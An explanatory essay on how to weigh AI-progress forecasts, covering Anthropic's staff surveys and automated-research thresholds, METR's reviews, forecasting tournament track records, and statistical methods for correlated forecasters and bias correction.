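METR's own experiments gave it another reason to be wary of the survey. In a randomised trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

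If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 with AI, and the developer thought it had taken 80. The task took about 1.5 times as long as the developer thought.

The Anthropic employees surveyed about Opus 4.6 estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. A gain of 100% means doing 100 minutes' work in 50. If they misjudged the time as badly as the developers in METR's study did, the work actually took about 74 minutes, and the gain was about 34%. An error of the size METR measured could therefore account for most of the reported gain. The 34% isn't an estimate of the true gain, because the people, tools and tasks in METR's study were all different.

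This error would make AI seem more capable than it is, but the wording and follow-up of Anthropic's survey probably made it seem less capable. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In February 2026 METR reported on a second experiment, with newer tools. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part and others held back tasks, probably including those on which AI would have helped most. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The first trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI has made them faster or slower.

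### What Anthropic changed

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that conversations with these respondents would lower the numbers, as they had in February, but this time it held none and published the raw answers.

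The two sets of raw answers are surprisingly similar. Five of 16 respondents (31%) initially thought Opus 4.6 could do the job within three months, compared with at most five of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6. Perhaps the second group applied a stricter standard. If not, answers to this question barely change when a model improves greatly, which is a good reason not to base a safety decision on them.

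Anthropic no longer did so. It decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. The company admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to show to others, and published examples of the model's failures to illustrate it. In one, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, some of them after asking it to check its facts. The examples help readers understand the judgement, but readers can't use them to test it, because Anthropic chose them to illustrate the model's limitations.

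A new measure was easier to check. Anthropic combined the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one score and checked whether the score was rising faster than before. If progress hasn't sped up, AI can't be speeding it up much. When progress has sped up, as it did with Mythos Preview, someone still has to work out why.

The threshold had changed too. Under the new policy, it was met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI sped up progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic revised the wording again in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Anyone comparing the company's ratings over time therefore needs to check which threshold each one refers to.

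In the August report, Anthropic also introduced CoBench, the test built from its own research problems. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that staff had already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, against the 85% that Anthropic thinks would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. A test with a published threshold is an improvement on a survey without one. But Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so Model 2 would presumably score higher on the full set.

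Even with these changes, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

METR reviewed the new report with much better access than before. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. That range is too wide to show whether AI alone has doubled the pace, which helps to explain why the threshold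 question was hard to settle.

Readers outside Anthropic can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

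"Reviewed by METR" can therefore mean quite different things. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had reviewed another part of the August report for METR under much tighter terms, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | The report, a private supplement and written answers to questions | Could redact text or veto publication; did neither |
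| Misalignment, October 2026 | Only the internal version of the report | Could redact text or veto publication; did neither |
| Automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information |

### An audit list for in-house numbers

The same five questions apply to a staff survey, an executive's forecast or an agency's risk rating.

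1. Whom did the organisation ask? Look for the number of people, how it chose them, and how long each had used the model. The choice can change the answer. Anthropic's earlier surveys concentrated on heavy users of its models, and when it included other staff in February 2026, the reported productivity gains were smaller. If only one person made the estimate, as with Clark's 60% forecast, treat it as one informed opinion.

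2. Which answers could they give? Someone who may enter any percentage can distinguish 1% from 45%. If the organisation offered boxes, report the full range that the chosen box covers, so that "<50%" doesn't turn into "very low". If it published only a word, ask what range of probabilities the word stands for.

3. Whom did it contact afterwards? Ask for the counts before and after any follow-up, with missing answers listed separately. If the organisation questioned only the people whose answers would have caused it trouble, use the original count as well as the final one.

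4. What did it record beforehand? The question, the threshold and the result that would change the decision should all have a date earlier than the first answer. Clark's forecast does well here, because it names an event, a year and a probability that people can check after 2028. A rating does badly if the organisation chose the evidence for it after its planned tests had failed to settle the matter.

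5. Who outside saw the evidence? Find out whether reviewers saw the raw answers or only summaries, and whether the organisation could veto or redact what they wrote. In a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested for itself the models used inside the companies. If no outsider has seen the evidence, the claim that the organisation has private information is itself something readers have to take on trust.

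## Checking how well outside forecasters have predicted AI

People outside a lab can rarely check its private evidence, but anyone can compare an old forecast with what happened. In 2016, in the earliest large survey on AI, AI Impacts asked 352 AI scientists when machines would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events after ChatGPT's release and judged the overall pace they predicted "just right".

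Later forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found an early sign of this in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, where forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores. But they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic measures, to a lesser extent.

### The 2022 tournament

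The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts for forecasts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and superforecasters had done about as well on them as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

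The AI questions look different on their own. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
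| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

On average, the experts gave these results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The experts were clearly closer, but neither group thought any of the results was more likely than not.

That doesn't prove that the experts understood AI better. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and there their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps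 specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress quickly. If so, we should be careful about crediting lab staff with special insight just because they also expected AI to improve quickly.

The superforecasters may be cautious because of where they learned to forecast. Murphy and colleagues explain that most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Assuming that things will stay roughly as they are is often a good starting point for a question about a border dispute, but it was a bad one for predicting AI benchmark results after 2022.

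Individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but even the median didn't beat the trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions suited these rules, because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, anyone comparing a lab's forecast with a panel's should also look at the trend line, and a panel that forecasts well below it should have a reason.

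### LEAP and the mathematics problem

The tournament's forecasters stopped updating a month before ChatGPT came out, which could reasonably explain why they predicted test scores that were too low. But the LEAP panel's early forecasts of test scores were also too low, even though the panel began in 2025, when systems like ChatGPT had been widely used for years.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that the best AI score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panellists predicted lower scores. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. The best AI score reached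 53% a year before that date.

Todd attributes the misses partly to the way benchmark scores grow. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 4%, then to 8%, 16% and 32%, so forecasters who see the first rise and add two points for the next six months will guess too low. Todd had also expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow partway back to the older trend, but it didn't.

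METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's May 2026 result for 80% success had already passed the public's forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year and nearly matched the median expert's forecast. The median superforecaster had forecast 3.5 hours. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October thought that was on track.

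The largest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these problems. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among the long-standing problems that mathematicians have resolved with substantial help from AI.

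A median date of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, but it implies a low chance. If the researchers had thought the chance was the same every year, an even chance over 30 years would mean a chance of 1 − 0.5^(2/30), or about 4.5%, in the first two. They probably thought the early years less likely than the later ones, which would make the figure lower still. Todd followed AI full-time but was hardly better prepared than the survey's respondents, giving 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, a forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

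### A survey about 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, ran a survey around the start of 2025 with much better results. It asked 421 people to make forecasts for the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the answers with events.

Respondents were generally young, and most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

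| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Verdict | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Close | 77% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software faults | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high | 87% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low | 86% |
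| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low | 70% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Too high | 73% |

The last column shows how well respondents judged their own uncertainty. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and about a third did. On the benchmarks, about 80% of these ranges contained the outcome on average. On revenue, only 58% did, so respondents were much too confident.

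The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30% below the outcome among people who answered before the announcement and roughly 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined median fell between the two. On the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the latest estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%. That was also close, though forecasters there could keep revising their estimates as the deadline approached.

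Even so, AI Digest's respondents expected 40% by the end of 2025, while most of the LEAP panel, asked months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The panel did worse despite having more distinguished members and more recent evidence. The survey doesn't show that people who expect AGI soon make better forecasts. When Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, the two groups' benchmark forecasts were about equally accurate, and the second group's slight lead could be due to chance.

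Some of the outcomes are also less certain than their decimal places imply. The RE-Bench result covers five of its seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, although other models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. Missing either result by a few points is therefore little evidence of how good the forecasters are.

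### Predicting OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest also asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Outsiders rarely forecast a lab's internal findings, so the question directly tests how much they can work out without the lab's evidence.

| OpenAI's rating | Median probability of a rise | What happened |
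|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | It rose |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | It rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | It rose |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

The Brier score for the three ratings that could be scored is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. Most of the error comes from the 30% forecast for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

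A model reached "high" there if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents focused on the first condition and doubted that models could invent anything truly new. They seem to have been right about that, but meeting the second condition was enough, and they underestimated how much a model could help a novice. Forecasters made a similar mistake about virology tests, which a later section covers.

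Respondents also had to predict how OpenAI would behave. Some sensibly suspected that the company would avoid reporting a higher level because a high rating brings scrutiny, but this made their forecasts too low. They could have done little to improve their forecasts on persuasion, because OpenAI both rates its models and decides what to rate. An outsider forecasting a lab's rating should therefore separately estimate the probability that the lab will change the scale.

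### Are lab leaders more accurate?

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasters' records over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that if leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

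If this ranking is right, the in-house side has the better record, which matters a lot for anyone weighing Clark's 2028 against LEAP's 2050. The ranking has some support, since even an error of a factor of three is small compared with predicting 30 years for a mathematical breakthrough that took two. But each part of it needs qualifying.

Superforecasters predicted the slowest AI progress in the 2022 tournament, but by 2026 they no longer expected slower progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier year for AGI, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050.

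Superforecasters also expected AI to overtake them sooner than experts or the public did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives LEAP's median dates for AI beating superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, and that today's superforecasters might do better. That is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it doesn't affect the LEAP forecast, because the panel was predicting when AI would beat those same 2024 scores. AI has probably matched those scores but not yet beaten them, so the question is still open, though the superforecasters'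 date looks closest.

The claim about leaders is harder to test, because few of them say anything precise enough to score. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, which no date or test could prove wrong. It also quotes Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which is compatible with AGI arriving in 2060.

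When leaders do name a date, they have often missed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only one came true: that an AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. It came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, who doesn't run a lab. The three settled forecasts by company leaders all failed:

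- Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025

The Ledger chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be unusually bold. So its score of none out of three probably understates how accurate leaders' predictions are overall.

Grading forecasts also takes judgement. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger marks this forecast as missed, citing a 17.3% rise in the number of US radiologists between 2014 and 2023. That rise shows it would have been a mistake to follow Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't measure how well software read scans in 2021.

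Forecasters can also keep pushing back the date they predict. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* noticed that Amodei had predicted something much like AGI in two to three years, and was still saying two to three years 20 months later. Someone who keeps repeating a forecast like that will eventually be right, and a scorer who looks only at the last version will judge them accurate.

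Todd's rule also becomes less useful over longer periods. In January 2025 Amodei said AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. That was two to three years away, and multiplying by anything from one to three gives a range from the end of 2026 to the end of 2033. A regulator would want very different plans for those two dates. Todd offered the rule for predictions about the next six months, and nobody yet knows whether it holds for longer ones.

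### What AI can do and what it changes

Forecasts of AI's test scores can go wrong in different ways from forecasts of its effects, such as companies replacing staff with AI. Since 2022, forecasters have usually underestimated test scores, though not on SWE-Bench Verified. Their errors about AI's effects follow no single pattern.

Forecasters badly underestimated revenue. AI Digest's respondents did so partly because the survey gave them an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times, which from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the shortfall, and the rest comes from revenue growing faster than the median forecast implied.

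A year later, the forecasts were again too low. Todd reports that LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress written by the AI Futures Project, had the top company earning $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the scenario was too fast overall. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate later revised to 75%.

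Use at work also grew somewhat faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But AI Digest's respondents expected public concern to rise about three times as high as it did. Most forecasters, including Todd, rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

So a panel's poor record on benchmarks is a reason to expect its next benchmark forecast to be too low, but not to bring forward its forecasts of unemployment or public alarm by the same proportion. The lab leaders' misses also support judging forecasts of AI capabilities separately from forecasts of social effects. Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce depended on what employers did as well as on how good the agents were, and a lab has much less private information about employers than about its own models.

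### Why a few questions make a weak record

Most AI forecasts scored so far share a bias that makes forecasters seem to underestimate the pace of progress more than they do. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of ten milestones an even chance of happening by 2030, and two have happened by the end of 2026. A reviewer who scores only those two will find that both came before the panel's date and conclude that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. Milestones that come after the panel's date can't count against that conclusion until after 2030.

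The tournament's olympiad question was of this kind, since forecasters had to name a year, and so was the mathematical problem in the AI Impacts survey. Questions with a fixed deadline, such as AI Digest's, avoid the bias because they resolve whatever happens. This is probably part of why their results are more mixed. But the bias can't explain everything, because the LEAP benchmark forecasts also had fixed deadlines and AI beat them early.

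Another problem is that related questions don't provide independent evidence. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65. Someone who initially favored neither group should then think the experts about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters to have the better picture of AI progress.

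But the four results weren't independent. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that one surprise raised all the scores. If we count the results as a single observation with a typical ratio, the evidence is only about 3 to 1. We would then be 74% sure that the experts understood AI better, rather than the 98% we get by treating the results as independent.

When questions are partly correlated, a standard formula estimates how much information they carry. If n questions have an average correlation of r, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four questions are worth 1.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under two, so adding more benchmarks of the same kind hardly helps. A track record becomes more informative much faster when its questions cover different subjects, such as mathematics, robotics, revenue and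 the law.

Comparing forecasters reliably takes many questions, even when the questions are independent. Suppose one forecaster's true average Brier score is 0.05 better than another's, but the gap on any single question varies with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average gap over n questions then has a standard error of 0.25/√n, so it takes 100 questions for the true difference to be twice the standard error. The tournament had 38 questions, only a few of them on AI. The three failed forecasts by company leaders are also a small sample, since someone whose predictions come true half the time would still miss three in a row one time in eight.

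LEAP's forecasts for 2026 can be checked at the end of December, and the tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. These results may not help with the longest-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

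## Finding and correcting errors the sources share

Suppose a lab and an outside panel both expect AI to automate AI research by about 2030. Their agreement is a reason to trust the date more only if they could have gone wrong separately. Lab staff and panellists study the same benchmark charts and read the same lab announcements, and anyone can look up the Metaculus forecast before giving their own. Some people also contribute to more than one source. Todd sits on the LEAP panel and reviews how well such panels have done, and de Neufville, a human forecaster, works with Preseen, whose AI forecasters compete against people on Metaculus.

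Averaging helps most when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If an AI will score 60% on a test, forecasts of 40% and 80% each miss by 20 points, but their average is right. Forecasts of 30% and 50% miss by 30 and 10 points, and their average misses by 20, which is no better on average than picking one at random. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, the decision researcher Jack Soll calls the first case "bracketing" the truth, and says it requires people with different information, training and ways of working.

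### What 300 experts are worth

*Error correlation*, written ρ, measures how much two sources err in the same direction on the same questions. It is 0 if one source's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always err together.

Suppose each of n forecasters has errors with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors then contains n terms of σ², one for each forecaster, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², which come from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

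σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of m independent forecasters has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The previous section applied the same formula to correlated questions. The idea behind it goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

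With ρ = 0.3, a panel of 300 experts is worth 300 / (1 + 299 × 0.3), or about 3.3 independent experts. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this correlation can be worth more than about 3.33 independent experts.

| Forecasters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
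| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, puts the usual correlation within human crowds at 0.1 to 0.3. The main result is that after the first few dozen people, more of the same kind add almost nothing. The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation, which is never quite true, but the result doesn't depend on those details.

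A big survey is still the right way to find out what researchers believe, and AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 of them gives a precise picture of opinion in the field. But a large sample can't correct errors that most of the field shares.

Finding people who make different mistakes improves a forecast much more than enlarging the panel. Suppose an analyst adds ten people whose errors are unrelated to those of the 300 experts, but correlated with each other at ρ = 0.3, as the experts' errors are. Averaging the two groups' means gives a forecast about as accurate as one from six independent forecasters, compared with 3.3 for the experts alone.

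### Shared evidence, copying and common bias

A high ρ doesn't reveal why the sources miss together, and the cure depends on the reason.

In-house estimates and outside forecasts often rely on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start by giving an event a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9. Both then read the same METR report, which multiplies the odds by four, so each arrives at 4:9, or 31%. An analyst who treats their forecasts as independent will count the report twice, multiply the original odds by 16, and conclude that the chance is 64%. The right answer is still 31%, though 64% would be correct if each had read a different report of the same strength.

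A forecaster may also copy someone else's number. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on half of its questions, and Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, points out that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Answering 50% to every question scores 50, and submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

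Averaging such a model with the market therefore means averaging the market with a slightly worse copy of itself. People copy the market too, and the superforecasters also saw the prices. One wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". Dominus cautions that a forecast's closeness to a market price doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at the forecast.

Forecasters can also share a bias without sharing evidence or seeing each other's answers. Many people could independently assume, as Todd did, that the faster progress of 2024 would slow partway back to the older trend, because trends often revert. A constant bias doesn't show up in ρ. If all 300 experts are 10 points too low on every question, and their other errors are unrelated, the correlation between their errors is zero. The formula would count them as 300 independent forecasters, but their average would still be 10 points too low.

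### Collecting estimates and tracing their evidence

Collecting each estimate before its author sees the others prevents copying. For this reason, Metaculus hides its professional forecasters' answers from the AI systems it compares with them. A lab can likewise write down and date its own estimate before anyone looks up the outside forecasts.

Even ordinary background reading can make a group's combined forecast worse. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020) examines Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. Users who viewed more public information made more accurate individual forecasts, but the average of all forecasts became less accurate because people gave less weight to what they alone knew.

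Forecasters can still discuss their answers. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* notes that researchers disagree about whether seeing other people's answers helps or harms a crowd, and Good Judgment cites experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals. Organisers can record each forecaster's private answer, let the group talk, and then record a second answer. The second answers may well be better forecasts, but only the private ones show how much the forecasters agreed before the discussion.

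The next step is to ask each source which one or two pieces of evidence changed its estimate most. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) makes this fairly easy for political questions, since it lists expert, crowd and AI forecasts separately and includes the AI systems' reasoning. Two sources belong in the same group if an error in the same chart would require both to change their forecasts.

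Suppose four sources give 40%, 45%, 50% and 45%, all mainly because of METR's time-horizon graph, and a fifth gives 10% because of data on how companies are hiring. The plain average is 38%. Averaging the first four to get 45%, and then averaging that with the fifth, gives 27.5%. Equal weights for the two groups are only a starting point, because the graph may be better evidence than the hiring data. But anyone who prefers 38% should have a reason other than the number of sources, since four of them rely mainly on the same evidence.

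### Estimating ρ from past errors

If two sources have forecast the same questions, an analyst can subtract the outcome from each forecast and correlate the two lists of errors. The forecasts should be made at about the same time, since a later forecaster knows more.

On yes-or-no questions, a raw correlation between two forecasters' errors exaggerates how much they think alike, because the same chance outcomes affect both errors. Suppose the questions are coin tosses, and both forecasters answer close to 50%, with small unrelated differences. Both are about 50 points too low when the event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. If their personal differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between their errors is 0.96, even though they have made no mistake in common.

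Short track records also make shared error hard to measure. Only 38 questions from the 2022 tournament have resolved so far, and with that many, a measured correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.15. The true value could easily be anywhere from zero to 0.6, so even a very large panel might be worth fewer than two independent forecasters, or it might be worth a great many.

There are no past errors for forecasts of AGI's arrival, so someone has to guess ρ. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) tested several ways of getting people to judge correlations. Asking for the correlation directly gave less variable answers than the other methods, and averaging the results of several methods could improve accuracy. An analyst could therefore ask a few people who know the sources well to estimate ρ directly, average their answers, and check whether the decision changes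 between a low ρ and a high one.

### Asking people to guess the group's average

Grouping works for whole sources, but researchers can rarely trace what each of 300 people on a panel has read. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, removed the need for this tracing by asking every panellist one extra question.

Suppose a panel is forecasting an AI model's score on a new test. All the panellists have seen a published chart that suggests 40%. Each has also privately tried the model on a few problems, and the results average 60% across the panel, which will turn out to be the true score. If the panellists give the chart and their own trials equal weight, their forecasts average 50%. A larger panel won't improve on this, because each new member also gives the chart half the weight.

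The extra question asks each panellist to predict the average of the others' forecasts. Panellists know that the others have seen the chart, but not how the others' trials went. Each uses their own forecast, which is 50% on average, as the best guess of the others' trial results, and assumes that the others also split the difference between those results and the chart's 40%. Their average guess is therefore (40 + 50) / 2 = 45%.

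The panel's forecast is five points higher than its guess, which shows that the private evidence supports a higher probability. Palley and Soll's simplest correction, which they call *pivoting*, raises the forecast by the size of that gap, to 2 × 50 − 45 = 55%. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, raises it by twice as much, to 3 × 50 − 2 × 45 = 60%, which is the correct answer in this example.

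Rilling proves that, for large crowds whose members each hold separate private evidence, this is the largest correction of its kind that never has a higher expected squared error than the plain average. On twelve datasets, from calorie counts to basketball results, the correction beat the plain average every time and every rival method on eight.

The method suits AI questions that are close to a toss-up much better than questions about small risks. In an experiment with biased coins, Palley and Soll found that pivoting helped most when the true probability was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. For small risks, the result can even be negative. If a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and guesses that others will say 4%, Rilling's formula gives −2%.

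The extra question also has to be asked before the panel's average is public, or people will look it up. LEAP's similar question about how panellists will vote in 2030 can't be used instead, because it is about future votes, not what the panel thinks now.

### Shifting the aggregate for a measured bias

Pivoting can't detect a bias that everyone shares. If everyone on a panel wrongly expects a trend to slow and assumes the others do too, their forecasts match their guesses about each other's forecasts, and the correction is zero. Such a bias can be found only by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

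The simplest remedy is to average the signed errors on earlier questions of the same kind and subtract the result from the new forecast. If a panel's forecasts of test scores have been 12 points too low on average, this correction adds 12 points to the next one.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models hedge towards 50%, for instance by forecasting 60% when 85% would be right. The researchers corrected this by pushing every forecast away from 50%. A crude version of their method is to square the odds, which turns 60% into 69% and 90% into 98.8%.

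Squaring the odds also turns 2% into 0.04%. If somebody fitted that correction to questions about elections and interest rates and then applied it to a forecast of catastrophe, the estimated risk would fall almost fifty-fold on evidence unrelated to catastrophes. Forecasters should apply a bias correction only to the subjects and the range of probabilities on which somebody measured the bias.

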